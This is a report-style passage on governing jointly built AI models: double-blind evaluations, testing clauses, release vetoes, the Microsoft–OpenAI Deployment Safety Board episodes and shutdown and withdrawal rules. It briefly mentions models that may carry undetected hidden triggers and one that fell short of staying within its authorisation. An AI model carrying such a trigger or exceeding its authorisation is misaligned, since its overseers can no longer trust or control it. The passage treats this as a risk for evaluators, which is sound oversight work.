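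In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first such test in which both the model and the questions were real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the audit institute AVERI tested a version of Gemini Flash Lite with unused questions from MLCommons, which maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google couldn't see the answers either.

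This enclave used a graphics chip, for which Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5%. They found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. The report gives neither the model's scores nor the total cost, so the pilot mainly shows that two organisations can complete the procedure.

The test still required more trust in Google than the design intends, because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's signature. Some of Google's code was proprietary, and AVERI accepted the setup knowing it could not inspect all of the code. A smaller partner should ask for an outside verifier. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets, which may eventually give partners a standard procedure to cite.

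Running a weak test in an enclave protects secrets but doesn't make the test stronger. If the evaluator sends 3,000 questions and every answer is harmless, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is still 0.1%, and the model may have a hidden trigger.

**Separately trained components.** Partners can also avoid pooling their data. In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), each data owner receives a copy of a model trained on public data. The owner freezes the shared parts, trains an additional component on its own computers, and sends back the component but not the data. A routing mechanism combines the components and chooses which ones handle each piece of text.

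The largest combined model had 37 billion parameters. Across 31 tasks it performed 41% better on average than the public model alone, and 10.1% better than earlier ways of merging separately trained models. The researchers simulated most of the seven "closed" datasets using available text, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work for hospitals or banks using their own records.

FlexOlmo's main attraction for partners is that they can remove a component. The data partner in the example could not undo its contribution once training was over. With FlexOlmo, the partners could remove both its component and the influence of its data. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without the component would also help them trace a known fault. But a component could still contain a hidden trigger that nobody has found, and it might reveal something about the data it was trained on. FlexOlmo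 lets data owners reduce the second risk by adding mathematical privacy protection during training.

The partners have to choose this design before training starts. It gives every data owner the weights of the public model, so a developer that wants to keep all its weights secret could not use it in this form.

### A minimum testing clause

The agreement should give an evaluator chosen by the partners without access at least these rights:

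1. *Model version.* The developer provides a fingerprint of the weights under test and a list of the system prompt, filters and tools. Before release, it confirms in writing that the public version matches or explains every difference.
2. *Safeguards.* The evaluator tests the model with safeguards on and off, and sees the reasoning records and output probabilities. The developer runs the evaluator's fine-tuning and white-box tests on its own machines.
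3. *Time allowed.* The evaluator has at least 20 business days, starting when the access works.
4. *Right to publish.* The partners' safety contacts receive the full findings. The evaluator may publish its methods, its conclusions and the limits on its access. The developer has ten business days to correct factual errors and request the removal of dangerous details or trade secrets, but it can't change the conclusions.
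5. *Retesting.* The results lapse if the developer retrains the model, loosens a safeguard or adds a tool, or if a serious incident casts doubt on them. The evaluator then decides which tests to repeat.

Under the EU's Code, twenty business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough to find obvious faults but rarely enough to design new tests. Over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluator works, so the clause also requires a comparison with the released version.

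The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* supports publishing as much as possible by default. An evaluator can follow that default and still withhold the prompts that produced an attack plan. For terms the clause doesn't cover, the partners can consult those of SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks and builds on AEF-1, a published standard for independent evaluations.

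The developer may still refuse some of this access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. If the developer won't provide a version without safeguards, for example, the evaluator would report that it could not rule out the dangerous ability. Approval of the release could then depend on resolving that point.

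Repeating a full audit after every small change would be too expensive, so the evaluator has to choose which tests to repeat. France's AI evaluation institute, in advice summarised by UK AISI, recommends starting with those that matter to the decision at hand. If the developer gives the model a web browser, the evaluator should retest what the model can do online before retesting whether it writes insulting jokes.

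## Approving, blocking and withdrawing a release

Finding a danger can stop a release only if someone has the power to block it. *Release approval* is a decision the partners must make before a model or feature reaches users. A partner with a *veto* can block the release alone by withholding approval. A partner with only a right to be consulted can object, but the developer may go ahead anyway.

A partner without a vote can still influence a decision if the developer depends on it. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, objected to two possible new directors, according to GeekWire's report of his court testimony. Microsoft had no vote on that board, but OpenAI depended on its money and computing power. A university that paid a twentieth of a project's cost would lack that influence and would need its rights in writing.

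### What makes a veto work

Suppose the public agency in the invented example has a veto, and the developer discovers a week before release that the model can guide an attack on a water utility. Six terms determine whether the agency can use its veto.

| Element | A workable term | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Review before anyone outside the project uses a new model, and before the developer adds a tool or loosens a safeguard | The developer decides that a change is too small to need review |
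| Evidence in time | Access and full test results 25 business days before launch; a new finding restarts the last five days | The agency gets a long report the night before |
| Named voters | One person and a deputy for each partner, neither with a bonus tied to the launch | A manager with no authority says yes in a meeting |
| Default of no release | A missing vote counts as a no | The developer treats silence as consent |
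| Record | A signed decision that lists every version and feature, sent to all partners and their directors | Someone later describes approvals that nobody gave |
| Control over the means of release | The host starts the model only after it receives the signed decision | Whoever has a working copy launches it |

The 25 days allow 20 for the evaluator's tests, as in the minimum testing clause, and five for the vote.

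Control over the means of release is the hardest of these to arrange. The simplest lock ties the approval to a fingerprint of the weights. The cloud company's software recalculates the fingerprint and won't start the model unless it matches the approved one. For a stronger lock, the developer encrypts the hosted copy and splits the key, so that the copy won't open without an outside keyholder's part. Neither lock affects a copy that the developer runs elsewhere. The fingerprint also doesn't cover the filters or the system prompt, so the approval has to list those separately.

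A partner that holds the model's weights can stop its own launch without a contractual mechanism. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* that in September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. OpenAI could do this because it had both the evidence and the model. A partner without access has to obtain the equivalent of both by contract.

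### The Deployment Safety Board

The best-known arrangement for approving releases jointly is Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft (2023) described in a submission to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit. The companies set up the board's processes in 2021, when no law required such a review. They agreed on capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger a review before a model is first released or later deployed. The review included a search for abilities the developers had not yet identified.

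Staff prepared documents for the board, using Microsoft's internal standard for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience building and launching models. The documents recorded how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through attempts to provoke harmful behaviour and, "as appropriate", evaluations by outsiders. By October 2023 the board had reviewed several advanced models, including GPT-4. After the board's review, Microsoft separately reviewed each product that used a model, because it could add safeguards to the product and measure whether they worked.

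A capability threshold makes sense as a trigger for review, but someone has to measure the capability before anyone knows a review is due. If the developer does the measuring, it has much influence over whether the board meets. A rule requiring a review of every new model is cruder, but a partner without access can check whether the developer has followed it.

Much less is known about how the board made decisions. The names of its members, the number of votes on each side and the rule for a tie do not appear to be public. The board may have given each company a veto, or been a place to discuss risks before one company decided. Its standards seem to have been loose at first. According to Lopatto (2026), Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

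No public document shows whether the board still operates, and the companies' 2025 and 2026 announcements don't mention it. Plaintiffs in one lawsuit claim that Microsoft approved GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so the joint process may have been running then. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for a testing system that combines evaluation by the company that builds a model, assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most serious risks. It doesn't include joint review by business partners, but this is weak evidence that the board has stopped operating, since the paper proposes public policy and doesn't set out to describe Microsoft's contracts.

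Zico Kolter chairs OpenAI's own safety committee. According to Courthouse News, OpenAI's chairman testified that the committee is a necessary part of the nonprofit's board. No public document gives Microsoft a vote on it. If the DSB has lapsed, Microsoft may now depend on its own product review and whatever its unpublished contract provides.

### GPT-4 in India

The clearest failure of the DSB, the partners' joint board, involved Microsoft, which hosted the model. In 2022, before GPT-4's public launch, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India who did not know about the test. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises the account in The New Yorker, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

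Microsoft spokesperson Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. Microsoft's 2023 submission to the British government said that the board reviewed GPT-4. That could still be accurate, because the review may have taken place between the test and the public launch in March 2023.

Accounts differ on who at OpenAI knew about the test. Madhyamam reports that nobody disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership at the time, but somebody at OpenAI advised against the plan and so must have known of it. The advice may have come from staff who did not tell their superiors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, lists the test among the things that Altman failed to tell the directors, which implies that he knew. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard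 about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident had been "kind of completely ignored".

OpenAI built the model, but Microsoft tested it in Bing against OpenAI's advice. Most discussions of unequal access assume instead that the weight holder will rush ahead while its partners try to slow it down. Microsoft could bypass OpenAI because it had a working copy of the model and owned the search engine, so OpenAI had no control over the release. If Bing's servers had needed OpenAI's signed approval to start the model, OpenAI could have stopped the test by withholding it.

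It may also have been unclear when the agreed review was required. It was due before a model's "first release", and Microsoft might not have counted a small test as a release. Drafters can prevent this argument by defining "release" to include any use by people who have not agreed to test the model. They should also require that every partner's directors be notified if the review is bypassed, so that a director doesn't have to learn of it in conversation.

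### The features that Toner checked

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* cites New Yorker reporter Ronan Farrow, who wrote that Toner asked for the documentation and found that the most controversial features had not been approved. The accounts are consistent if the one approved feature was among the less controversial ones.

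Someone had evidently kept a record, since Toner was able to check, but the directors did not receive it automatically. The chief executive, who had an interest in the launch, gave them a spoken summary, and only a director suspicious enough to ask for papers could discover that it differed from the record. In a project with several partners, the same thing could happen at each organisation, since a partner's representative on the approval board also reports to managers who want the product. The board's secretary should therefore send the signed decision directly to every partner's directors.

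Listing the features in that decision would also have helped. "GPT-4 is approved" could mean the model alone or the model with everything OpenAI planned to add to it. A director who reads that the board approved feature A and postponed B and C doesn't need to rely on anyone's memory.

### Whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review

The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, was about whether the model needed a review at all. The best evidence is recorded testimony from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. It was shown in May 2026 at the trial of a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth,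 she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

What happened next is less certain. According to AI Directory, a website that summarises AI news, Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, gave Murati an account that did not match Altman's, and she made sure the model went through the board anyway. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at the trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The two versions cannot both be right if they refer to the same model and review. Murati was there and Molo was arguing for a client, so her version deserves more weight, but the claim that the review took place comes from AI Directory, which is a weak source.

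According to another version, in a news story reposted by Sarkari Forms, McCauley testified that Altman wrongly claimed GPT-4 Turbo needed no review before "its launch in India". This story probably merges two incidents, because the Indian test took place in 2022, about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo.

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who voted to dismiss Altman, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo with a section on Altman's alleged lie about Kwon's opinion of the DSB. That section repeats Murati's evidence and doesn't corroborate it. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* shows that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that Sutskever never spoke to Kwon. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed that.

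The process lacked a review trigger that someone other than the executive launching the product could apply. "Legal says we don't need it" should never be enough to cancel a review. The agreement can require a written exemption, signed by a named lawyer and sent to all voters at least five business days before launch, and let any voter demand the review anyway. Murati apparently did something similar on her own initiative, but a less persistent executive might have taken Altman's word for it.

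On April 11, 2026, Altman responded to The New Yorker's investigation on his blog. He admitted that he had made mistakes and had avoided conflict when he and the board fell out in 2023, according to AI Directory (2026). Avoiding conflict is different from giving directors false information, so the admission doesn't settle what he told them about the approvals. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by saying Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor of his own AI company. Musk's motive is a good reason to be careful with his lawyers' claims, but it matters less for what Murati said under oath.

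An outside investigation after the dismissal could have resolved some of this, but according to Tech Brew, it produced no written report. A partner that relies on such an investigation should insist on a written report, with trade secrets removed if necessary.

### Who can switch a model off

A partner may discover only after release that it should have voted no. Withdrawal then depends on where the copies are.

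| Where the model runs | Who can stop it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | Every copy held by someone else |
| The cloud company's service | The cloud company, or the developer if the service needs its key | Stored files and backups |
| A partner's own copy | That partner | Versions it has retrained |
| Computers of people who downloaded published weights | Each person separately | Practically everything |

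A host can stop a model within minutes by refusing new requests. That may not be enough if the model is working as an agent on a long task, with passwords and access to other systems. The host also has to end the tasks in progress and cancel the agent's credentials. It should save the logs before deleting anything, because investigators will need them. The partners should rehearse these steps before launch and keep the last approved version ready for customers who can't manage without a model. A tested replacement would have reduced the disruption when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

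OpenAI told Democrats in the US House of Representatives that it was building an automated shutdown capability (Constantin, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, September 2026). Such a tool can stop only the copies of a model that it can reach. A partner should ask whether it works on the cloud company's machines, who can trigger it and who can disable the tool.

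Regulators can demand a withdrawal too. Constantin notes that the European Commission has been able to order a model off the EU market since August 2026. If the agency in the example is the provider, the order would go to the agency, which couldn't carry it out alone because it has neither the weights nor the servers. Its contract should oblige the developer and the cloud company to carry out any such order within 24 hours, even if they think the Commission is wrong. They can still help the agency challenge the order afterwards.

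### Separate copies and licences that survive a dispute

Suppose the cloud company in the example has its own copy of the model and a licence until 2032, the year Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models ends. The developer finds a dangerous fault and takes the model off its service. The cloud company disagrees about the danger and keeps selling the model. Unless the licence has a safety exception, the developer may have no right to stop the sales, and a court could take months to decide.

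Cloud companies have an understandable reason to want a licence that the developer can't suspend. GeekWire reported that Nadella testified Microsoft was taking a "massive dependency" on OpenAI and wanted to be sure of access to the intellectual property. If OpenAI could suspend the licence whenever it declared a safety problem, Microsoft would lose much of that assurance.

A suspension clause can protect both sides if an independent expert promptly reviews each suspension. Any partner with written evidence of a serious danger could require all holders to stop using the affected version for up to ten business days. The expert would decide within that time whether the suspension continues. If the expert found no serious danger, every copy would go back into service, and a partner that had acted in bad faith would pay for the lost sales. The clause has to cover modified copies, since a retrained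 version may have the same fault. It also has to outlast the rest of the agreement, because partners are most likely to ignore each other's warnings after they have fallen out.

The clause works only if the partners know where the copies are. Each weight holder should keep a register of its copies, backups and retrained versions, with the name of the person responsible for each. Fingerprints help identify exact copies, but retraining changes the fingerprint, so the register has to record which version came from which. At the end of a licence, the holder should certify that it has deleted its copies. A dishonest partner could lie about this, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a file no longer exists anywhere.

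### Published weights cannot be recalled

Once a developer publishes weights, it can remove the download page and cancel the licence, but it can't delete the files from other people's computers. Many of those people may be anonymous or in countries where the developer can't realistically enforce anything. They don't need the developer's servers to run the model, so the developer can't cut them off either. If it publishes a safer version, they can ignore it or remove the added safety training by fine-tuning.

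The AI Act distinguishes *withdrawal* of an AI system, which prevents further supply, from *recall*, which aims to get the system back or disable it. Once a model's weights have been published, withdrawal slows their spread, but recall is practically impossible. A withdrawal order may still be worthwhile in the first few hours, before many people have made copies.

Publishing the weights should need its own approval, separate from any vote to offer the model through an interface. The partners could require every veto holder's consent and at least six months of hosted use before publication. During those months, they can study real conversations and switch the model off if they find something alarming. The delay would hold back researchers who need the weights, but the partners can reduce this problem by giving selected researchers supervised access in the meantime.

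### Objections to vetoes

Developers have good reasons to resist giving vetoes to partners that can't inspect the model, the most obvious being delay. Suppose the model in the example would earn $365 million in its first year. If the tests run while the developer is finishing the product, the vote adds five business days, which delays about $7 million in sales. That is tolerable once or twice a year, but a developer may change its model every week. If the partners had to vote on 50 updates a year, they would be voting almost constantly and would soon start approving updates without reviewing them.

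The partners can limit reviews to new models, new tools and looser safeguards. Repairs that only tighten a safeguard can be released at once, with notice to the voters, because waiting would leave users exposed. The partners will disagree about some cases, such as a new filter that blocks more dangerous requests overall but lets through a few that the old one blocked. In doubtful cases, any voter should be able to call for a review within two business days of the notice.

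If a release goes ahead automatically when the voting deadline passes, a developer can gain by sending incomplete evidence and waiting. The voting period should therefore start only once the evidence is complete, and silence should still count as a no. To stop a lazy or obstructive voter from blocking a release by not voting, the agreement can send the matter to an expert the day after the deadline.

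Commercial misuse is a more serious objection, particularly when the veto holder sells competing models and could cite safety to hold back a product that threatens its own. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI shows that a commercial veto can also work against safety. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another developer that came closer to building AGI safely, and to assist it instead. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, had made this promise his main safety demand in the negotiations. According to Tech Brew, he found out as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto any merger that put the promise into effect. This account comes from Amodei's own notes, and he has since co-founded a competitor. It still shows why a partner has to read the investment terms alongside the safety terms.

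An agreement can make objections harder to misuse by requiring them to be in writing, cite evidence and name the danger. "We are not comfortable with this launch" would not be enough. A partner without access may be unable to cite evidence the developer has withheld, so the developer's refusal of agreed tests should also be a valid ground for objecting.

Shared approval can also blur responsibility, because each of four partners may assume that another has checked the difficult part. Microsoft ran its own product review after the DSB's, but two reviews are safer than one only if neither group of reviewers is less careful because of the other. The signed decision should therefore record what each voter examined. The data partner might confirm only that it has read the report on the training data, while the developer remains responsible for the tests and for the accuracy of what it tells the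 others. At the Musk trial, David Schizer, a governance expert hired by Musk's side, was asked to assume that Altman had skipped a required review. Piedmont Exedra reported that he said a board could not accept that even if the model turned out to be safe. The same standard would suit a joint project, since a release that turns out safe by luck is no evidence that the next one will be safe.

An independent expert acting as tie-breaker answers part of each objection. Suppose three partners each have a veto, and each would block 10% of safe releases and 50% of dangerous ones, with independent errors. Together they would block 27% of safe releases and 87.5% of dangerous ones. If the tie-breaker overturned 80% of the blocks on safe releases and 20% of those on dangerous ones, about 5% of safe releases and 70% of dangerous ones would still be blocked. Both figures are better than the 10% and 50%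 for a single partner with an unreviewed veto.

Real partners will do worse than this, because they usually read the same test results and so make the same mistakes. The agreement should name the expert and a substitute before any dispute. They need more than the test results, so it should give them at least the access that the partners' evaluator had. They should have ten business days to reach a decision, and the release waits while they decide. All partners should share the expert's fee whatever the outcome, since a small partner that risked paying all of it might never object.

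A partner with a small stake might not get a veto. It can ask instead for the right to refer a release to the expert, which pauses the launch for ten days but leaves the decision to the expert. The data partner in the example could probably obtain this right, because the developer would risk a short delay rather than an indefinite block.

Governments may eventually take over some of these decisions. Microsoft now wants the law to require government testing before the release of the most advanced models, partly because governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. For dangers such as biological weapons, a government laboratory would probably be a better referee than a private expert. But a less advanced model could fall outside such a law and still be dangerous to its users, so its funders would have to appoint a referee themselves.

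## Votes, data and duties in research consortia

Members of a publicly funded research consortium usually vote on shared decisions. Under the standard European contracts, a partner without access to the model can defend its own work, money and property, but it has little say over the model's release if its only concern is harm to the public.

### The three documents

Three documents normally govern a European project. In the grant agreement, the funder promises money and every member accepts duties in return. The template for Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, is the European Commission's *HE MGA* (2026). In the consortium agreement, the members settle votes, access and liability among themselves. Many start from DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024), a template by a group of European research organisations. BayFOR's *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026) lists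 the main changes in the template's March 2026 update. None concerns votes or vetoes, so the 2024 rules on these probably still apply. The third document, the licence, sets the terms on which outsiders may use the finished model.

If the consortium agreement conflicts with the grant agreement, the grant agreement prevails, so members cannot use a vote to release themselves from a promise to the funder.

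### Unfinished work and the funder's powers

Under the Horizon Europe terms, members are jointly responsible for the technical work. If one fails to do its part, the others must get someone else to do it without extra funding. Each member normally repays only its own debts to the funder.

A worried member therefore can't stop a model by refusing to work on it. Suppose the data partner in the invented example withholds its last batch of data because it thinks the model is becoming dangerous. The other members would have to find a replacement, and they could declare the data partner in breach. Some grants pay a fixed sum for each completed package of work, so the refusal could also cost other members their payments. According to DESCA's commentary, the member in breach may have to compensate them.

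One advantage of leaving the project is that the funder gets a chance to read the member's safety objection. When the coordinator asks the funder to end a member's participation, the coordinator must give reasons and include the member's opinion, or proof that it asked for one. But after leaving, the member must keep granting access to what it contributed, so it can't withdraw its data.

A member can also warn the funder without leaving the consortium. The European Commission's template grant agreement requires members to immediately report anything likely to affect the project or compliance with the agreement, which includes a duty to meet the "highest ethical standards". A finding that the model can guide an attack on a water utility arguably has to be reported under this rule. DESCA's confidentiality rules exempt disclosures that the grant agreement provides for, so reporting to the funder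 is probably the safest way to raise an alarm outside the consortium.

The funder may not be able to do much in time. It can suspend payments or end the grant over a serious breach of ethics or security rules, but it must first send a letter and allow 30 days for a reply. Cutting off the money also doesn't stop a release, because the members own the results.

The funder has more power over information that carries a security recommendation. If the recommendation restricts disclosure of the information, members need the funder's written approval to publish it. While the project is still being planned, a member that foresees a danger can ask the funder to attach such a recommendation to the weights and test results.

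Under some calls for proposals, the funder may also object when a member wants to sell its results, or license them exclusively, to an organisation in a country outside the programme. Open release avoids this check, because publishing weights under an open licence is neither a sale nor an exclusive licence, and the same organisation could then download them freely. Only stricter calls, which limit participation for security or strategic reasons, require approval for every licence to an organisation in an excluded country.

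### Access for members that need it

Members must give each other free access to results they need for their own tasks. Under DESCA, a member needs access if its task would be impossible, significantly delayed or much more expensive without it. The member must show this itself, and it may use what it receives only for the agreed purpose.

The agency's access to the weights in the example therefore depends on its job in the project. It has a good claim if its task is to test whether the model can assist cyberattacks, although the developer might answer that an interface is enough. It has no claim if its task is to organise conferences, however worried it is. The project description should name a member to carry out white-box tests, so that addressing the safety concern is an assigned task.

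Material that a member held before the project is harder to access. DESCA covers it only if the members have listed it in an attachment, so a developer that leaves its older training data off the list has no duty to show it to anyone. A data owner that lists its data can't later withdraw it without the other members' approval. The right to request access for commercial or further research use also normally ends a year after the project, which may be before anyone discovers a danger.

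The funder may have better access than some consortium members. EU institutions can use the results, presumably including the model weights, free of charge to develop and monitor EU policy.

### A veto for a member's own interests

DESCA's decision-making body is the General Assembly, where each member has one vote. A motion needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and two-thirds of the members must attend or send a representative.

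A member may veto a decision that would severely affect its own work, costs, liabilities, intellectual property or "other legitimate interests". A coordinator that counts as the model's provider under EU law could base a veto on its liabilities. A public agency with a legal duty to protect people might argue that public safety is one of its legitimate interests. A university with no such duty has the weakest case, because it would have to present a danger to the public as harm to itself, perhaps to its reputation.

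The veto applies only to Assembly decisions, and DESCA's list of those decisions does not include releasing a model. The members that produced a result own it and may publish it after giving the others 45 days' notice. Another member has 30 days to object, but only to protect its own results, earlier material or confidential information, and can ask for a delay of at most 90 days.

These rules help the data partner if the model can reproduce its patient records. It could object that publishing the weights would harm its interests in those records. It might also have a full veto, since no member may publish another's unpublished material without written approval, but it is unsettled whether publishing weights counts as publishing the records the model can reproduce. Neither argument applies if the danger is that someone could use the model to attack a water utility.

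A commercial launch may avoid the notice period, because the rule covers public disclosure of results and not their commercial use. Joint ownership can weaken control further, because one of DESCA's options lets each joint owner license the results to outsiders without asking the others. Members should not choose this option for a model that might be dangerous.

The agency could ask the Assembly to forbid the release, but the ban would need two-thirds of the votes. The developer could also veto the ban, because losing the launch would severely affect its costs and intellectual property.

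A ban might also come too late. In the example, the developer's staff find the danger a week before launch. An extraordinary meeting needs seven days' notice, so the Assembly could not meet before launch day. Its decision becomes binding only when members have accepted the minutes, and they have 15 days to do so. A written vote is quicker, but members must have at least 10 days to respond.

### Who can pass a release and who can block it

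Suppose the four partners change the template so that a release needs the Assembly's approval. The table compares two voting rules, one vote per partner and votes in proportion to funding, each requiring a two-thirds majority. In each row, the listed partners vote for the release and the others vote against it.

| Partners voting for release | One vote each (3 of 4 needed) | Votes by funding (66.7% needed) |
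|---|---|---|
| Developer and cloud company | 2: blocked | 80%: passes |
| Cloud company and agency | 2: blocked | 75%: passes |
| Cloud company and data partner | 2: blocked | 65%: blocked |
| Developer, agency and data partner | 3: passes | 40%: blocked |
| Cloud company, agency and data partner | 3: passes | 80%: passes |

If each partner has one vote, any two can block a release, but none can do so alone. If votes are weighted by funding, the cloud company can block a release alone, and the developer and the agency can block one together with their combined 35%. The data partner's 5% never changes the result.

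In the last row, the Assembly approves a release that the developer opposes. The developer can still withhold the weights unless the agreement requires it to hand them over, and no agreement should require this while a safety objection is unresolved.

Absences can change the result because only votes cast count under DESCA. If the data partner misses the meeting, the developer and the cloud company can outvote the agency two to one. In a consortium of 20, a meeting of 14 is valid and 10 votes are enough, so half the members can approve a release. Requiring approval from two-thirds of all members would prevent this.

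The wording of the motion matters as much. If the developer and the cloud company favour release and the other two partners oppose it, a motion to approve the release and a motion to forbid it both fail. The developer can then release the model if it doesn't need approval.

The cloud company, which paid $600 million, will object that the other three partners could outvote it after together paying $400 million. That objection is fair for budgets but weaker for safety, because a partner's spending doesn't measure how many people a bad release would hurt or how well the partner understands the danger. The partners could weight votes by contribution when deciding budgets and give each partner one vote on releases.

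### Warranties, liability and warnings

Under DESCA, members don't guarantee that what they give each other is fit for its purpose, and the recipient alone is liable for how it uses what it receives. So the agency probably can't recover its losses from the developer merely because a model it was given turns out to be dangerous. It has a better claim if the developer was careless with test results, since members must take reasonable measures to ensure that the information they supply is accurate.

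Members generally don't have to compensate each other for lost profits or other indirect losses. For direct losses, they cap each member's liability at one or two times its share of the project's costs. In the example, the developer would owe the other partners at most $200 million or $400 million in total, and the data partner $50 million or $100 million. These limits don't apply to deliberate acts, gross negligence or claims by injured outsiders.

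The template gives members more reason to fear publishing a dangerous test result than staying silent about it. Lost profits are recoverable after a breach of confidentiality, so a member that publishes the result to warn people may owe the developer its lost profits, possibly without any cap because it acted deliberately. If a member carelessly forgets to mention the result, it owes nothing for the others' lost profits.

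### Changes to the standard terms

Five additions would make the template usable by a member worried about the public:

1. *Release.* Every release, including a commercial launch, needs the approval of two-thirds of all members, with one vote each. A missing vote counts as a no.
2. *Public danger.* A member may veto a release by giving written evidence of serious danger to people outside the consortium. The independent expert named in the agreement reviews the veto.
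3. *Immediate effect.* A safety veto applies as soon as the coordinator receives it. No other member may veto it in turn.
4. *Testing.* The project description names a member to test the model and lists the access it needs.
5. *Warnings.* A good-faith safety warning to the funder, a regulator or someone in danger is not a breach of confidentiality.

The members should show these terms to the funder before signing. The European Commission's template requires them to publish results as soon as feasible, subject to security rules and legitimate interests. A safety veto should fit within those exceptions, but the funder might disagree, and its agreement with the members would override these terms.

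### Four projects

The best-known shared models from research projects have relied less on formal votes than on working groups and on whoever ran the computers.

BigScience was a research workshop in 2021 and 2022 in which Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers. It produced BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow then started BigCode, which built the StarCoder models for writing code. OpenEuroLLM, an EU-backed consortium, is building models for European languages. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus model with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS.

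| Project | Main funders | Weights and data during training | Release decision | How data owners could object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience, BLOOM (2022) | French public bodies, with computing time worth about €3 million; Hugging Face | Engineers working on the French state computer had the weights; anyone could follow the training logs | Working groups; no formal vote by institutions is known | Organisers asked some data providers for permission, but much of the text came from web crawls |
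| BigCode, StarCoder (2023) and StarCoder2 (2024) | ServiceNow and Hugging Face, later Nvidia | Whoever trained a model had its weights; much of the training data was public | A steering committee under ServiceNow and Hugging Face | Programmers could look up their code and ask for its removal |
| OpenEuroLLM (running) | EU and national governments | Division of access among members not public | Members' voting rules not public | Not public |
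| Apertus (2025) | Swiss public institutions | The Swiss institutions' own teams | The same institutions, as far as is known | Website owners could block crawlers; people could request deletion of personal data |

BLOOM's licence bans uses such as spreading disinformation and giving medical advice. It also reserves a right to restrict forbidden uses remotely, which is impractical once people have downloaded the weights. The licence may deter a company that worries about lawsuits, but probably not an anonymous attacker.

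Before training StarCoder, BigCode removed the code of programmers who had opted out. Those who found their code later could keep it out of future versions of the dataset, but the trained model had already learned from it. For StarCoder2, ServiceNow, Hugging Face and Nvidia each trained one of three models, so a company could have the weights of one while still waiting for the others. According to BigCode's governance card, the head of the steering committee decided as a last resort when the community couldn't agree. This rule is clear, but it gives ordinary contributors no veto.

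Apertus's developers applied website owners' current objections to older crawls, so owners who had only recently blocked crawlers could still keep their pages out of the training data. For personal data, the developers planned a filter based on deletion requests and advised users to install updates every six months. The filter was not available at launch, and anyone who had downloaded the model could choose not to use it.

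OpenEuroLLM shows how early a consortium can commit to a release. It has 20 members and a budget of €37.4 million, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. The Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM* lists supercomputing centres in Barcelona and Jülich among the members, and whichever members run the training will presumably have the weights first. The expected results in TA ČR's *Open European Family of Large Language Models*, a Czech state record, include published training data and models for 37 languages. The members therefore planned to publish before there was a model to test. A member that later wanted to stop a release would be asking the others to miss a promised result.

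According to the same record, Charles University in Prague, the coordinator, is responsible to the Commission for all parts of the project. Its own share of the project budget is 94 million koruna (roughly €3.8 million), about a tenth of the total, and half of that share comes from the Czech state. The university also shares responsibility for an Open Strategic Partnership Board, but the record doesn't show whether that board can delay a release.

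OpenEuroLLM receives its EU money from the Digital Europe programme, which uses a different grant agreement template, the European Commission's *DEP MGA* (2023). The template contains the same duty to publish, with the same exceptions, but its publication rules give members no notice period and no procedure for objecting. Some calls require publication under an open-source licence. A member's power to object therefore depends on the consortium agreement, which OpenEuroLLM does not appear to have published.

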